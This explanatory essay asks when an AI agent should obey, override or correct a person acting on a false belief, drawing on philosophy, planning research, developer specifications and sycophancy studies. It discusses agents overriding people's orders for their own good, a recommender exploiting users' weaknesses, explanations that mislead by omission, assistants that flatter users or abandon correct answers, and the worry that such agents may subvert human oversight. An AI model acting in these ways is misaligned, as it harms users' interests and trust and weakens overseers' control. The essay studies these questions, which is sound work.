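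Missing features are more dangerous. Suppose a coffee robot can add zero, one or two spoonfuls of sugar, and the only feature in its model of a person's preferences is the amount of sugar. A positive weight on sugar makes two spoonfuls best and a negative weight makes none best, but no weight makes one spoonful better than both alternatives. The robot therefore treats every order for one spoonful as a mistake and serves none or two instead.

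Milli and colleagues simulated people choosing among ten actions with ten features. Agents that lacked some of the features disobeyed too often, and the autonomy advantage could become negative, meaning the person would have been better off with a blindly obedient agent. Agents with extra, irrelevant features obeyed more than agents with the correct features. They still did better than a blindly obedient agent, and eventually gained the full autonomy advantage as they learned that the extra features didn't matter. A builder who is unsure what people care about should therefore include too many features rather than too few.

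An agent whose model leaves out something a person cares about can mistake a sensible order for one based on a false belief. For example, a shopping agent might track prices but not ingredients, and work for someone who nearly always buys the cheapest snack. One day the customer orders a more expensive bar because they are allergic to peanuts and the cheapest one contains them. The agent infers that the customer misread a price and sends the cheapest bar instead.

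Extra features also have a different effect when the person's error persists. If the agent has a feature for "is box A", it can explain Fred's orders by inferring that he likes the box. If his errors were random, the weight on this feature would shrink toward zero as orders accumulated, but because his false belief persists, each new order is further evidence that he likes the box. The extra feature still makes the agent more obedient, but this effect no longer fades as the agent learns.

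### A test before disobeying

Milli and colleagues suggest a trial period in which the agent obeys the first $B$ orders and uses them to check its own model. For each order, it estimates the weights $\hat\theta_1$ from that order alone, and then checks whether these weights would have led it to the same action. Its score is the share of orders that pass:

$$\tilde{\mathcal O}_1=\frac1B\sum_{i=1}^{B}\mathbf 1\Big\{\arg\max_a \hat\theta_1(o_i)^{\top}\phi_i(a)=o_i\Big\}$$

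Here $\phi_i(a)$ is the list of features of action $a$ at step $i$. A maximum-likelihood agent with a good model should score close to 1, because some set of weights should account for almost any single order. If the score is below $1-\epsilon$, for some small $\epsilon$, the agent keeps obeying. Otherwise it starts to act on its estimates. If four of the coffee robot's first ten orders are for one spoonful, it scores 0.6 and keeps obeying.

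In the simulations, a trial of ten orders improved the results of agents with missing features, and after the trial, agents with none missing did no worse. But the test needs enough options that a bad model can't explain every order. With only two boxes or two snack bars, an agent can explain any order by putting some weight on a single feature. The shopping agent would pass by supposing that its customer likes high prices, and Fred's agent by supposing that he dislikes diamonds. The test can detect a poor list of features, but it can't establish that a person's beliefs are true.

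Milli and colleagues conclude that agents should eventually decide for themselves which orders to follow, but should err on the side of obedience for now. How strongly they should favor obedience depends on how harmful it would be to wrongly obey an order or wrongly disobey one.

### When overriding pays

In the box example, let $p$ be the agent's probability that the diamond is in box B. Let $k$ be what it costs Fred to have his order overridden, measured in the same units as the diamond. This might include annoyance, lost trust in the agent and whatever he values in making the decision himself. Suppose also that the agent has no chance to talk to him first. Handing over box B is worth $100p-k$ and handing over box A is worth $100(1-p)$, so overriding pays when

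$$100p-k>100(1-p) \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad p>\frac12+\frac{k}{200}$$

| Override cost, $k$ | Overriding pays if $p$ is above | Expected gain from overriding at $p=0.95$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 90 |
| 20 | 60% | 70 |
| 50 | 75% | 40 |
| 90 | 95% | 0 |
| 100 | 100%, so never | −10 |

If the prize is worth $V$ instead of 100, the threshold is $1/2+k/2V$, so the agent needs less confidence when Fred has more to lose.

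All this assumes that $p$ is accurate. Suppose the agent reports 95% confidence but is right only half the time in cases like this one. Then box B is worth $50-k$ and box A is worth 50, so obeying is better by $k$. If the override cost $k$ is 20, the agent expects each override to gain Fred 70, but on average it loses him 20. Even with $k=0$, overriding would be no better than obeying.

Even a well-made agent can get into this position. Suppose Fred and the agent each identify the right box 95% of the time, and their errors are independent. The agent has a reason to override Fred only when they disagree, and then exactly one of them is wrong. The chance that the agent is right and Fred is wrong is 0.95 × 0.05, and the chance of the reverse is the same. So the agent is right in only half of the disagreements, even though it is right in 95% of all cases. If Fred were right 90% of the time,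 the agent would be right in 68% of the disagreements, which justifies overriding him only if $k$ is below about 36.

The agent can avoid this mistake by treating Fred's order as evidence about where the diamond is before settling on $p$. The agents in Milli and colleagues' model use orders only as evidence of what the person wants, because the person and the agent already have the same facts.

A builder can check an agent against past disagreements in which the truth later came out, but this takes a fair number of cases. If the agent was right in 15 out of 20, its true accuracy could plausibly be from 51% to 91%, which is too wide to show that it clears a threshold of 60%. With 75 out of 100, the range narrows to about 65% to 83%.

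### Mill's unsafe bridge

The formula treats being overruled as a harm that a large enough benefit can outweigh. John Stuart Mill took a stricter view in *On Liberty* (1859), but he allowed some interventions. Suppose a man is about to cross a bridge that others have found to be unsafe, and there is no time to warn him. Mill thought anyone may seize the man and turn him back without really infringing his liberty, because liberty means doing what one wants, and the man "does not desire to fall into the river". For this case, the formula's $k$ is close to zero.

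Mill thought others could forcibly stop a person from crossing an unsafe bridge only if the harm was certain and there was no time to warn him. When there is only a risk, the person alone can judge whether his reason for crossing is good enough, so others should warn him and then let him go. Mill made exceptions for children, people who are delirious, and anyone too excited or absorbed to think properly.

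Demanding certainty is like setting $k$ at 100 in the box example, but only while the stakes stay the same. If the diamond were worth 1,000, an override cost of 100 would let the agent overrule Fred whenever it was more than 55% confident, while Mill's rule would still allow only a warning.

His reason for the rule doesn't fit Fred very well. A man may cross a shaky bridge to reach a sick child, and a passer-by who knows everything about the bridge may not know that. Fred has no comparable reason to want an empty box. If the agent is right about Fred's reward function, it isn't overlooking a private motive. But the agent could easily be wrong about that, as in the peanut example.

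Mill applied the same thinking to the sale of poisons. He thought the law could require a warning label, because a buyer "cannot wish not to know" that the contents are poisonous. But he opposed requiring a doctor's certificate for every sale, because it would obstruct people with legitimate uses for poison.

Elsewhere in the essay, Mill argues that a person's voluntary choice is evidence that they find what they choose desirable, or at least endurable. Fred's order is good evidence that he wants the diamond, but it supports choosing box A only to the extent that his guess about the contents is reliable.

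### What Fred has reason to do

Bernard Williams discussed a similar mistake in *Internal and external reasons* (1981). A man wants a gin and tonic and believes that the liquid in front of him is gin, but it is petrol. Williams says that the man only thinks he has a reason to mix it with tonic and drink it. A desire gives no reason for an action if the desire depends on a false belief, or if the person is wrong that the action would satisfy it. The man's desire to drink the liquid depends on a false belief. His desire for gin doesn't, but drinking petrol won't satisfy it.

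If the man drinks the petrol, he acts rationally given what he believes, and his belief explains what he does. So Fred can reasonably ask for box A even though he has no reason to take it. He even has a reason to take box B without knowing it, because Williams allows that people can have reasons they are unaware of, if the unknown fact is relevant enough to what they are doing.

Williams also limits what others can claim on a person's behalf. In a story by Henry James, Owen Wingrave's family insists that he has a reason to join the army because all his male ancestors were soldiers, but Owen hates everything about military life. If nothing he cares about would lead him to enlist, however well he thought it through, then in Williams's view the family's claim is very probably false. Unlike giving Fred box B, which relies on something Fred already wants, signing Owen up for the army would not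 rely on anything he wants, even if the agent called his dislike of the army a mistake.

This account explains what Fred has reason to do, but it does not follow that someone else may do it for him. A friend would need a further argument, such as Mill's, to justify grabbing the glass of petrol.

### What a better-informed Fred would want

The idea that an agent should serve informed preferences also has a history in philosophy. Railton (1986), in *Moral Realism*, describes Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill and craves a glass of milk. Lonnie is dehydrated without knowing it, and milk would make him worse. Railton imagines Lonnie-Plus, a version of Lonnie who has full knowledge of Lonnie's body, mind and circumstances and reasons without error. Lonnie-Plus would want Lonnie to want clear fluids, so clear fluids are good for Lonnie.

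The test is what Lonnie-Plus would want for himself if he were in Lonnie's position, with Lonnie's tastes and ignorance. In his own position, Lonnie-Plus might want nothing to drink because he is not ill, and he has no use for further information because he already has all of it. An agent that asked only what a perfectly informed person would choose for themselves could deny Lonnie a guidebook because Lonnie-Plus doesn't need one.

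Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, answers an objection from the philosopher David Enoch. Enoch argued that changing a watch's batteries makes sense because the correct time doesn't depend on the watch. But if a person's desires are what make things good for them, there should be no separate fact for better-informed desires to match. Sobel replies that the extra information shows people what they are choosing. Someone testing which ice cream they like best should clean their palate before each taste, because otherwise they could be judging a mixture of ice cream and toothpaste. Cleaning it makes the test more accurate, but the answer still depends on what the person likes.

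This supports handing Fred box B, since all he learns is which option contains the thing he wants. The method becomes harder to use as the amount of imagined information grows. Railton grants that fully informing someone might change their psychology and so disturb the interests one is trying to find. He also leaves open whether the order in which a person learned things would affect the result. Sobel notes that critics often complain that nobody could know much about what such an idealised person would want. An agent can predict fairly well what Fred would ask for if he learned one fact about two boxes, but it would mostly be guessing at what he would want if he knew everything. If it acts on that guess, it may be substituting its own opinion for his.

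### The case for letting Fred be wrong

Some philosophers object to overriding a person's order even when the agent has the facts and the person's goals right. Arneson (1980), in *Mill versus paternalism*, distinguishes freedom, the opportunity to act on one's desires, from autonomy, the right to make voluntary choices about one's own affairs and take responsibility for the results. Giving Fred the diamond may widen his future options, since he could sell it, but it still takes away a decision that was his to make. *The Duty Against Paternalism* goes further, arguing that even defective choices deserve protection, including those of children and animals, who can be free without being fully rational. On this view, respecting someone's freedom means intervening only with their consent.

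Mill's man on the bridge is a difficult case for the consent view, because he can't consent in time and would be grateful afterwards. An agent that works for the same person every day can avoid this problem by getting consent in advance. Fred could tell it to bring him the diamond wherever it is, or to follow his orders to the letter. Once he has given the first instruction, the agent can hand over box B without overriding him in any important sense.

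*How wrong is Paternalism?* rejects the common view that interfering with someone's autonomy for their own good is always wrong overall. That view requires a morally relevant difference between stopping people from harming themselves and stopping them from harming others, and the paper argues that neither well-being nor autonomy can adequately explain that difference. If that is right, autonomy should be counted in $k$ as a serious cost, but it does not rule out the calculation.

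People can also benefit from their own mistakes. Mill endorses Wilhelm von Humboldt's idea that the proper end of human life is the "highest and most harmonious development" of a person's powers, and people don't develop their judgment if someone else always decides for them. Suppose that opening an empty box would make Fred more careful, raising his chance of success by 10 percentage points in each of his next 12 choices, each involving a diamond worth 100. The lesson is then worth 120, more than the 90 he loses today. Many mistakes, such as drinking petrol, teach people little or nothing, though. Fred learns from his only if he sees the result, connects it with his guess and faces similar choices later.

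The hardest objection is that the agent decides which beliefs are false. The rule picks the action with the highest expected reward in the real world, and in practice it has to use the agent's estimate of that world. For example, a Jehovah's Witness might refuse a blood transfusion because she believes God forbids it. A doctor who thinks there is no God could describe her as another Fred. In the doctor's view, she wants to do God's will but is wrong about the facts, and the transfusion would serve her other goals. By the same reasoning, an agent that considers a religion false could override every choice based on it.

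The patient's case differs from Fred's because Fred would accept a way of settling the disagreement. He and the agent both expect that opening the boxes will show who is right, and if box B holds the diamond, Fred will agree that he was mistaken. The patient and her doctor have no such test. An agent has a much better claim to act on the facts when the person would accept the evidence it relies on. Many disputes, such as those over diets and investments, fall in between, because people accept some evidence but disagree about what it shows.

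The answer may also depend on the agent's job. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that AI systems should meet standards suited to their social roles, agreed on by the people affected, instead of simply matching one person's preferences. We expect a pharmacist to refuse a dangerous prescription but a waiter to bring an unhealthy dessert, even if both assign the same value to $p$.

### How developers strike the balance

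Developers of language models have to decide much of this before any user gives an order. In *Our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), OpenAI has models follow a chain of command, which covers its published rules and applicable instructions from OpenAI, developers and users. Models should follow it even when some people would disagree with the result in a particular case. OpenAI says this is because it values human autonomy and intellectual freedom.

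Anthropic relies more on the model's judgment. *Claude's new constitution* (2026) says that broad principles cope better with new situations than rules applied mechanically, though it keeps some fixed rules for especially dangerous behaviour. It also tells Claude, as quoted by The Decoder, to treat users as "intelligent adults capable of deciding what is good for them", so this reliance on judgment does not permit Claude to overrule people for their own good.

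A commenter on a forum post of *Claude's new constitution* describes a dispute over which approach is safer. Some people the commenter knows favour training models to obey, because a model with its own long-term goals might decide it has to subvert human oversight for the greater good. Overriding a mistaken order could therefore do harm beyond the single case, because an agent that learns to overrule Fred about boxes may also become more willing to overrule the people trying to correct it.

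### The risk of knowing people's errors

To decide whether Fred is mistaken, an agent has to know something about the kinds of mistakes he makes. Gorman and Armstrong (2022), in *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities*, argue that it is more dangerous for an AI system to know how people make mistakes than to know what they value. A system that knows only what people want has to offer them something they value to achieve its own goals, while one that knows only their weaknesses can exploit those weaknesses and give nothing in return.

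They illustrate this with a simulated service that recommends one video a day from a choice of 1,000. The system's goal is to get the user to watch to the end. Each video has five features that relate to what users enjoy, such as genre, and five that relate to tricks, such as cliff-hangers. Each user has matching scores for their tastes and their susceptibility to the tricks. If $\Delta_R$ is the distance between the video and the user's tastes, and $\Delta_p$ the distance between its tricks and the user's weaknesses, then

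$$\Pr(\text{watches to the end})=e^{-\Delta_R^2-\Delta_p^2} \qquad\qquad \text{user's reward}=10-100\,\Delta_R^2$$

A reward of zero is the value of whatever the user would have done instead. A system with information about users' tastes and weaknesses got them to finish about 77% of its videos, but their average reward was about −2.4. A system that chose the video each user would like best got them to finish 46%, and their average reward was about +3.

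The other systems started with less information and learned from what users watched. One that started with information only about users' tastes did the least harm at first, then became more harmful as it learned their weaknesses. One that started with information only about users' weaknesses exploited them as much as it could at first, then became less harmful as it learned what users liked. Both were equally good at getting videos watched, so a company that measured only views could not have told them apart.

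Whether users end up below zero depends on numbers that Gorman and Armstrong chose. A completion rate of 77% corresponds to a combined squared distance of about 0.26. Tastes and tricks enter the formula symmetrically, so tastes account for about half of that distance, or 0.13, and users lose out whenever this part exceeds 0.10. If their alternatives had been a little less attractive, with 15 in the formula in place of 10, the same videos would have left them better off than not watching, though the system that serves their tastes would still have done better.

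The simulation also suggests that withholding knowledge from a system with a bad goal offers only temporary protection, because every system that pursued views moved toward the same result, whatever it knew at the start. Gorman and Armstrong are particularly concerned about that early period because an AI system still in development may gain power over people before its developers finish teaching it what they value.

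Gorman and Armstrong advise developers to teach AI systems human values directly, instead of having them learn biases and then deduce values from behaviour. This counts against estimating beliefs and preferences jointly, which deliberately models where a person is wrong. Armstrong (2022) announced their paper in a forum post, *AIs should learn human preferences, not biases*, which drew no lasting discussion. Work on preference learning suggests, in reply, that a system can't learn what people want from their behaviour without some assumption about their errors. Gorman and Armstrong accept this, and propose that developers supply labelled assumptions, for example that someone who is red in the face and shouting insults is probably angry and not enjoying it. They concede that writing a full list by hand would be prohibitively complex.

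False beliefs also differ from the weaknesses in the simulation. A person who learns that cliff-hangers are a trick may keep watching them, but Fred will stop asking for box A as soon as he believes that the diamond is in box B. An agent that knows about his mistake could exploit it by selling him the empty box, but it could also correct the mistake by telling him, which an agent that knew only his values could not do.

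## Correcting the person's belief or acting as they expect

Telling Fred where the diamond is takes one sentence, but in most tasks the agent knows many things that the person doesn't, so it has to decide which to mention. It can also do what the person expects and explain nothing. Research on human-aware planning, which studies how robots should plan when people watch them or work with them, has formalized both options.

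### Doing what the person expects

In this research, a plan is a sequence of actions that reaches a goal, and each action has a cost. The robot plans with its own model of the task, $M_R$, which covers the starting situation, what each action needs and does, and the goal. The person has a different model of the same task, $M_H$. Let $C(\pi,M)$ be the cost of plan $\pi$ according to model $M$, or infinity if the plan would fail, and let $C^*_M$ be the lowest cost that any plan has in that model. An explicable plan really works, and to the person it looks close to the best plan:

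$$C(\pi,M_R)<\infty \qquad\qquad C(\pi,M_H)\approx C^*_{M_H}$$

Zhang, Sreedharan and colleagues (2015), in *Plan Explicability and Predictability for Robot Task Planning*, give the example of a robot that has to darken a room. Breaking the light bulbs might be the cheapest plan for a robot that has trouble moving around, but people expect it to close the blinds or switch off the lights. Zhang and colleagues therefore have the robot minimise

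$$\text{cost}(\pi)+\lambda\cdot\text{distance}(\pi,\pi_H)$$

where $\pi_H$ is the plan the person expects and $\lambda$ sets how much a surprise counts.

Nobody can observe $\pi_H$ directly, so the researchers use labels to estimate the distance. People watch a plan and mark which task each action seems to serve, if any. The plan's explicability is the share of actions that get a task, so a plan scores 0.8 if four of its five actions get one. A model trained on these labels predicts the scores of new plans.

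They tested this on a robot that builds towers from blocks. Some blocks were heavy and took more effort to lift, but looked just like the light ones. The optimal plan could therefore look needlessly long, because the robot moved several light blocks to avoid lifting a heavy one. Thirteen people watched videos of eight tasks, chosen because the optimal plan was likely to look odd. The average explicability was 0.78 for the optimal plans and 0.98 for the explicable ones, and people gave them average comprehensibility ratings of 6.92 and 9.65 out of 10. In a separate simulation, plans chosen to be easier to follow averaged about 1.5 steps longer than ordinary plans, which took about 23 steps.

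The robot does some extra lifting here, but the people still get their tower, and a predictable robot is safer to work beside. For Fred, the explicable plan is to hand over box A, which wouldn't puzzle him until he opened it. An explicable plan is servile when it serves the person's own goals worse than another plan would, and this loss outweighs whatever the person gains from not being surprised.

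### Changing what the person expects

The alternative is to keep the best plan and correct the person's model, which Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2017), in *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, call model reconciliation. An explanation $E$ is a set of corrections to $M_H$, and every correction has to agree with the robot's own model. The explanation is complete if the robot's best plan $\pi^*$ is also the best plan in the corrected model:

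$$C(\pi^*,\,M_H+E)=C^*_{M_H+E}$$

The robot looks for the complete explanation with the fewest corrections. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024), a book on this line of work, still defines an explanation this way.

One of their examples is the Fetch robot, which has to tuck in its arm and lower its torso before it moves, or it may topple over. Someone who doesn't know this expects the robot to move a block in three actions: pick it up, drive and put it down. The robot's best plan has four, because it tucks its arm before driving. The robot can't act as the person expects, because it could fall over. Instead, it can tell the person that driving requires a tucked arm. Once that single correction is added to the person's model, the four-action plan is optimal in that model too.

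In test problems where the person's model contained ten errors, the shortest explanation usually needed two or three corrections. In a delivery problem with five errors, it needed four or five. Finding the shortest explanation can be slow, because the robot may have to try many combinations of corrections and work out the best plan under each. In one set of problems, the search took 2 to 19 seconds when the person's model had three errors, and between 48 seconds and nearly two hours when it had ten.

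Chakraborti and colleagues assume that the robot already knows $M_H$. In practice, the robot would have to estimate it, for instance with a method like the one Gong and Zhang use to infer beliefs from ratings.

### Trading explanation against cost

A robot can also correct some of the person's beliefs and act partly as they expect. *Balancing Explicability and Explanations* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati, 2017) describes a robot that has to photograph a spot inside a collapsed building, while a commander outside has a map from before the collapse. Rubble now blocks the route the commander expects. The robot can clear other rubble and take a route close to the expected one, which requires one correction to the map. Or it can use a passage that opened when walls fell, which is easier for the robot but requires three corrections.

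Their method considers pairs of a plan and an explanation, where the plan looks best to the person once they have heard the explanation. From these it picks the pair that minimises

$$|E|+\alpha\,\big(C(\pi,M_R)-C^*_{M_R}\big)$$

Here $|E|$ is the number of corrections, and $\alpha$ is how many corrections the robot would make to save one unit of cost. If $\alpha$ is zero, the robot explains as little as possible, regardless of the plan's cost.

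The researchers report average costs and explanation lengths for plans on a set of such maps. The averages come from different groups of cases, but we can illustrate the rule by treating them as three options on a single map.

| Plan | Cost | Corrections | Score at α = 0.1 | Score at α = 0.3 | Score at α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best plan | 5.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Compromise | 8.5 | 1 | 1.3 | 1.9 | 4.0 |
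| Expected plan | 16 | 0 | 1.05 | 3.15 | 10.5 |

The robot chooses the plan with the lowest score, so it follows the expected plan when $\alpha$ is below about 0.13, the compromise up to 0.5, and the best plan above that. The plan the commander expected has almost three times the cost of the best plan.

A low $\alpha$ makes sense when the robot has a poor radio link. It can also make sense for a while after a software update, when the robot could introduce its new manoeuvres gradually to avoid alarming its user. But the formula counts only drawbacks for the robot. Chakraborti and colleagues acknowledge that it leaves out the effort a person needs to understand an explanation. It also leaves out any harm that results from the person staying mistaken, as when a commander sends in a rescue team using the old map.

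### How people give and receive corrections

*Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2018), an empirical study with the same main title as the earlier paper, tested these ideas on people. In one experiment, 22 participants played the robot and corrected a teammate's map to justify 12 routes. Those with no limit on how much information they could give mostly passed on every difference between the maps. Those told to use as little as possible mostly produced the shortest complete explanation. In both groups, people were more confident that the corrections were necessary than that they were sufficient, and many added written comments. Some left out facts that the teammate would discover by watching. For example, a teammate who sees the robot drive through a corridor they thought was blocked can work out that it is clear.

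In the other experiment, 27 people played the commander and judged whether the robot's routes were the best available or merely workable. A correct answer earned 50 points, a wrong one lost 20, and asking for an explanation deducted 5. Most people who asked for an explanation then judged correctly, even when it could establish only that the route would work. Participants asked less often when the route was already the best one on their own map, but still did so about a third of the time. The scoring probably encouraged this, because an explanation that settles the question raises the expected score of anyone less than about 93% sure. The researchers had also threatened a 400-point penalty for approving an impossible route.

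The experiment included no impossible routes, so it shows that people can use true corrections from a reliable robot, but not that they would notice a false one. Most participants strongly agreed that their trust in the robot had grown, which was reasonable because it never misled them.

### Robots that track false beliefs

A robot can correct a false belief only if it notices it. Hellou, Vinanzi and Cangelosi's *Bayesian Theory of Mind for False Belief Understanding in Human-Robot Interaction* starts from an experiment on young children that closely resembles Fred's case. An adult put a toy in one box, someone else moved it to another box, and the adult then struggled to open the now-empty first box. If the adult had watched the toy being moved, the children helped open the empty box, apparently assuming that the adult wanted that box for some other reason. If the adult had been out of the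 room during the move, the children opened the box with the toy instead.

The researchers simulated a robot in the children's place, which had to infer both what the person believed and whether they wanted the toy. It estimated both well when the person was standing at a box. Its estimates of what the person wanted were worse when the researchers included moments the person spent elsewhere. If the person wanted the toy half the time, the robot estimated that they wanted it about 40% of the time or less.

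Angelopoulos, Hellou and colleagues (2025), in *Robot, Did You Read My Mind?*, developed the method further and studied how people react to such a robot. In an online simulation, 110 participants tidied a room with a robot. Each of them saw where a ball and a teddy bear were and was asked which side the robot should start on. Fog then covered the room, and the toys swapped places. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of four robots:

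| Robot takes account of | What it does when it reaches a toy |
|---|---|
| Beliefs and wishes | Reports the swap and asks whether to take this toy or go to the other |
| Beliefs only | Reports the swap and takes the toy |
| Wishes only | Says it is picking up the object the person suggested, and takes the wrong toy |
| Neither | Goes to the side the person did not choose and says it is picking up the object |

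Participants found both robots that reported the swap more transparent than either robot that did not (p ≤ 0.008). The transparency measure combined how well people understood what the robot was doing, how well they could predict it, and how far it did what they expected. Asking a question after reporting the swap made no significant difference.

Angelopoulos and colleagues expected people to trust the most transparent robot most, but the data did not support this. Trust differed significantly only between the robot that reported the swap without asking and the one that ignored both beliefs and wishes (p = 0.014 for trust in its performance and 0.006 for moral trust). With six possible pairs of robots on each scale, only the difference in moral trust would remain significant after a standard correction for multiple comparisons.

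The robot that considered only people's wishes was servile, but its mistake did little harm because every robot eventually put both toys away. People might have valued the question more if the wrong toy had caused them a problem. The study also measured people's impressions, so it does not show whether their beliefs became more accurate.

### When telling Fred is the best option

In Fred's case, the agent puts the chance that the diamond is in box B at $p = 0.95$. Suppose that telling him costs $c = 1$ in time and attention, and that he accepts the correction with probability $a = 0.9$. If he accepts, he takes box B, and otherwise he gets box A. The value of telling him is

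$$a\cdot 100p+(1-a)\cdot 100(1-p)-c \;=\; 0.9\times 95+0.1\times 5-1 \;=\; 85$$

Obeying without comment is worth 5, and overriding him is worth $95-k$, where $k$ is again the override cost. Telling him therefore beats overriding him whenever $k$ is above 10. It also beats silent obedience as long as Fred accepts more than about 1% of the time, because saying a sentence takes little effort compared with the value of a diamond.

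| Chance that Fred accepts | Value of telling | Overriding is better if $k$ is below |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 94 | 1 |
| 90% | 85 | 10 |
| 50% | 49 | 46 |
| 10% | 13 | 82 |

If Fred distrusts the agent, telling him is worth less, and at 10% acceptance overriding him seems better according to the table. But someone who distrusts an agent will probably also resent being overruled by it, so $k$ goes up as $a$ goes down. It is often better to show him. If the agent can open both boxes in front of him, he gets the diamond wherever it is, which is worth 100 minus the cost of opening them. This beats telling him if the cost is below 15 at 90% acceptance, or below 87 at 10% acceptance.

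Talking also takes time. Suppose there is a 50% chance that someone else takes the diamond during the conversation. Telling is then worth about 42 instead of 85, and overriding is better if $k$ is below 53. If there is no time to talk and Fred has left no instructions for such a case, the agent has to use the threshold for overriding.

When the agent can undo its action, it can hand over box B, explain why, and keep box A within reach. Fred then loses little if he disagrees. This would not work if opening one box destroyed the other.

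### How correction fails

Telling the person, like overriding them, depends on the agent's confidence being accurate. If the agent claims 95% confidence but is right only 20% of the time, obeying Fred is worth 80, telling him is worth 25 and overriding him is worth $20-k$. A trusted agent that gives bad advice does nearly as much harm as one that overrides people, because people nearly always do what a trusted agent recommends.

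Telling is safer than overriding only if Fred is more likely to refuse the agent's advice when it is wrong. He might remember seeing someone move the diamond, for example. Suppose the agent really is right 95% of the time, and Fred accepts its advice 92% of the time when it is right but only 52% of the time when it is wrong. He still accepts 90% overall, but telling is now worth 88.8 instead of 85. The agent can help him judge when to accept its advice by giving its evidence and confidence along with its conclusion. Fred can check "I saw it go into box B this morning" more easily than "take box B".

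Model reconciliation makes no such allowance, because it treats the robot's model as the standard and moves the person's model toward it. If the robot's map is wrong, a complete explanation makes the commander's map wrong in the same way. Chakraborti and colleagues mention that a person could correct the robot, and that a robot unsure of the truth might have to consider several models, but they leave both to future work.

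An explanation can also mislead by what it omits. In the collapsed building, a robot that keeps its explanation short tells the commander only that one path is blocked. The method guarantees that the rubble route now looks best to the commander, but the robot knows of a better route through the new passage and doesn't mention it. What the robot said was true and made the commander's map more accurate, but the commander now wrongly believes the rubble route is best. The rule that every correction must be true does not prevent this. Chakraborti and colleagues note that without that rule, a robot could also deceive people with explanations it knows to be false.

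Short explanations can also stop working when the person learns more. The Fetch robot's user has learned that driving requires a tucked arm. If they later learn that it also requires a lowered torso, they will expect five actions, because they don't know that tucking the arm also lowers the torso. The robot's four-action plan will look wrong again, even though the user's beliefs are more accurate. To prevent this, the researchers search longer for an explanation that no later correction can undermine. Here, that explanation is that driving requires a lowered torso and that tucking the arm lowers it.

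Several explanations may tie for shortest. The survey *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable AI Planning and Decision Making* (2020) reports that people value some of these more than others, even when they are equivalent in theory. The number of corrections in an explanation is therefore only a rough guide to whether it will help someone understand.

People may also accept a correction without understanding it. Fred might take box B because the agent usually knows best, and still believe that the diamond was in box A. A builder can test for this with a question whose answer depends on the corrected fact. Suppose someone swaps the contents of the two boxes while Fred watches. If he understood the correction, he should ask for box A. If he asks for box B again, he learned to name box B without learning that the diamond had been in it.

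The opposite can happen too. Angelopoulos and colleagues simulated a person who wants the ball, hears that the toys have changed places and still tells the robot to pick up the toy in front of it. Their model infers that the person keeps the false belief until the person sees the robot holding the teddy bear. That is plausible, but the person might also have understood the correction and decided that the order doesn't matter. The robot would find out by asking "Do you want the teddy bear first, then?" rather than repeating the correction.

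### What developers tell their models

OpenAI's Model Spec sets out how its models should behave. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026), an August 2026 revision clarifies how assistants should handle false or unsupported premises. Under an earlier addition, from October 2025, the model should acknowledge the feelings of users who show signs of delusions or mania "without reinforcing inaccurate or potentially harmful ideas". This guidance separates sympathy from agreement, two things that an agent trained on approval tends to confuse.

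In September 2025, OpenAI added principles for models that take actions, comparing the model to a consultant with an agreed scope of work. The model should stay within that scope, disclose irreversible side effects and prefer reversible approaches. An agent that follows these principles could hand over box B only if its instructions allowed that, and it would have to tell Fred.

OpenAI's latest revision of its Model Spec dates from 29 October 2026. According to OpenAI's announcement, reproduced in Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026), the revision reorganises the document around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. It also gives more guidance on how models should understand what people intend and use judgment in unfamiliar situations. Two of the five values conflict in Fred's case. Faithfulness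 to his intent favours box B, while respect for his agency favours leaving the choice to him. Telling him where the diamond is serves both values, as well as honesty.

OpenAI also measures whether its models follow these rules. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) presented tests for this in March, before the August and October revisions.

The clearest guidance on mistaken users in the January 2026 text of Claude's constitution (Askell and Carlsmith) is the bug-fix example, which corresponds to telling Fred and letting him decide. If Fred refuses to believe the agent, following this rule gives an expected reward of 5, whereas overriding him would have given $95-k$.

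The constitution also considers the case where Claude is mistaken. Anthropic wants Claude not to undermine people's ability to oversee and correct it, and for now ranks this above Claude's other ethical judgments. One reason is that current models can do harm because of "mistaken beliefs". So Claude may tell its overseers they are wrong, but it should not prevent them from correcting it, even if it is confident that they have the facts wrong.

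## Testing language models for deference to users' mistakes

Written rules set out how a model should treat a mistaken user, but only tests can show whether it follows them, and training on approval can make it less likely to do so. Suppose a user writes that people use only 10% of their brains and asks for a comment. One answer agrees and another corrects the user. In this invented example, raters who know the claim is false choose the correction 90% of the time, and raters who believe it choose agreement 80% of the time. Agreement then wins most comparisons if more than 57% of raters believe the claim. When users rate their own conversations, nearly everyone rating the answers to such a message believes the claim, because they are the people who sent it.

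A reward model can learn to favour agreement even from raters who are always right. If most of what users say is true, the better answer usually agrees with them. A reward model that can't check the facts can therefore predict ratings fairly well from agreement alone, but it will also give high scores to answers that agree with false claims.

### Early evidence

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, examined 15,000 pairs of answers from Anthropic's public data on which answers people find helpful, to see whether raters favored agreement with the user. GPT-4 compared the answers in each pair on 23 features, such as which was more truthful and which better matched the user's beliefs. A statistical model used these features to predict which answer the rater had chosen, and it was right for 71.3% of new pairs. Matching the user's beliefs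 was consistently among the best predictors, although no single feature changed an answer's chances of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points. More truthful answers were also more likely to be chosen.

The researchers also wrote answers to 266 common misconceptions. The reward model behind Claude 2 scored a persuasive answer that agreed with the misconception above a bare correction 95% of the time. A correction with an explanation usually scored higher than the agreeing answer, but for the hardest misconceptions the agreeing answer still scored higher 45% of the time. Crowdworkers also chose the truth less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. They had no internet access, but they were judging answers to other people's misconceptions, so users rating their own conversations might do worse. The agreeing answers were also unusually persuasive, because the researchers had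 picked each one from 4,096 attempts.

Sharma and colleagues tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. The assistants gave more positive feedback on poems and arguments that the user claimed to have written or to like. They also gave up correct answers when the user replied "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", and Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions. When the user tentatively suggested a wrong answer, the assistants' accuracy fell by up to 27%, and Llama 2's fell the most.

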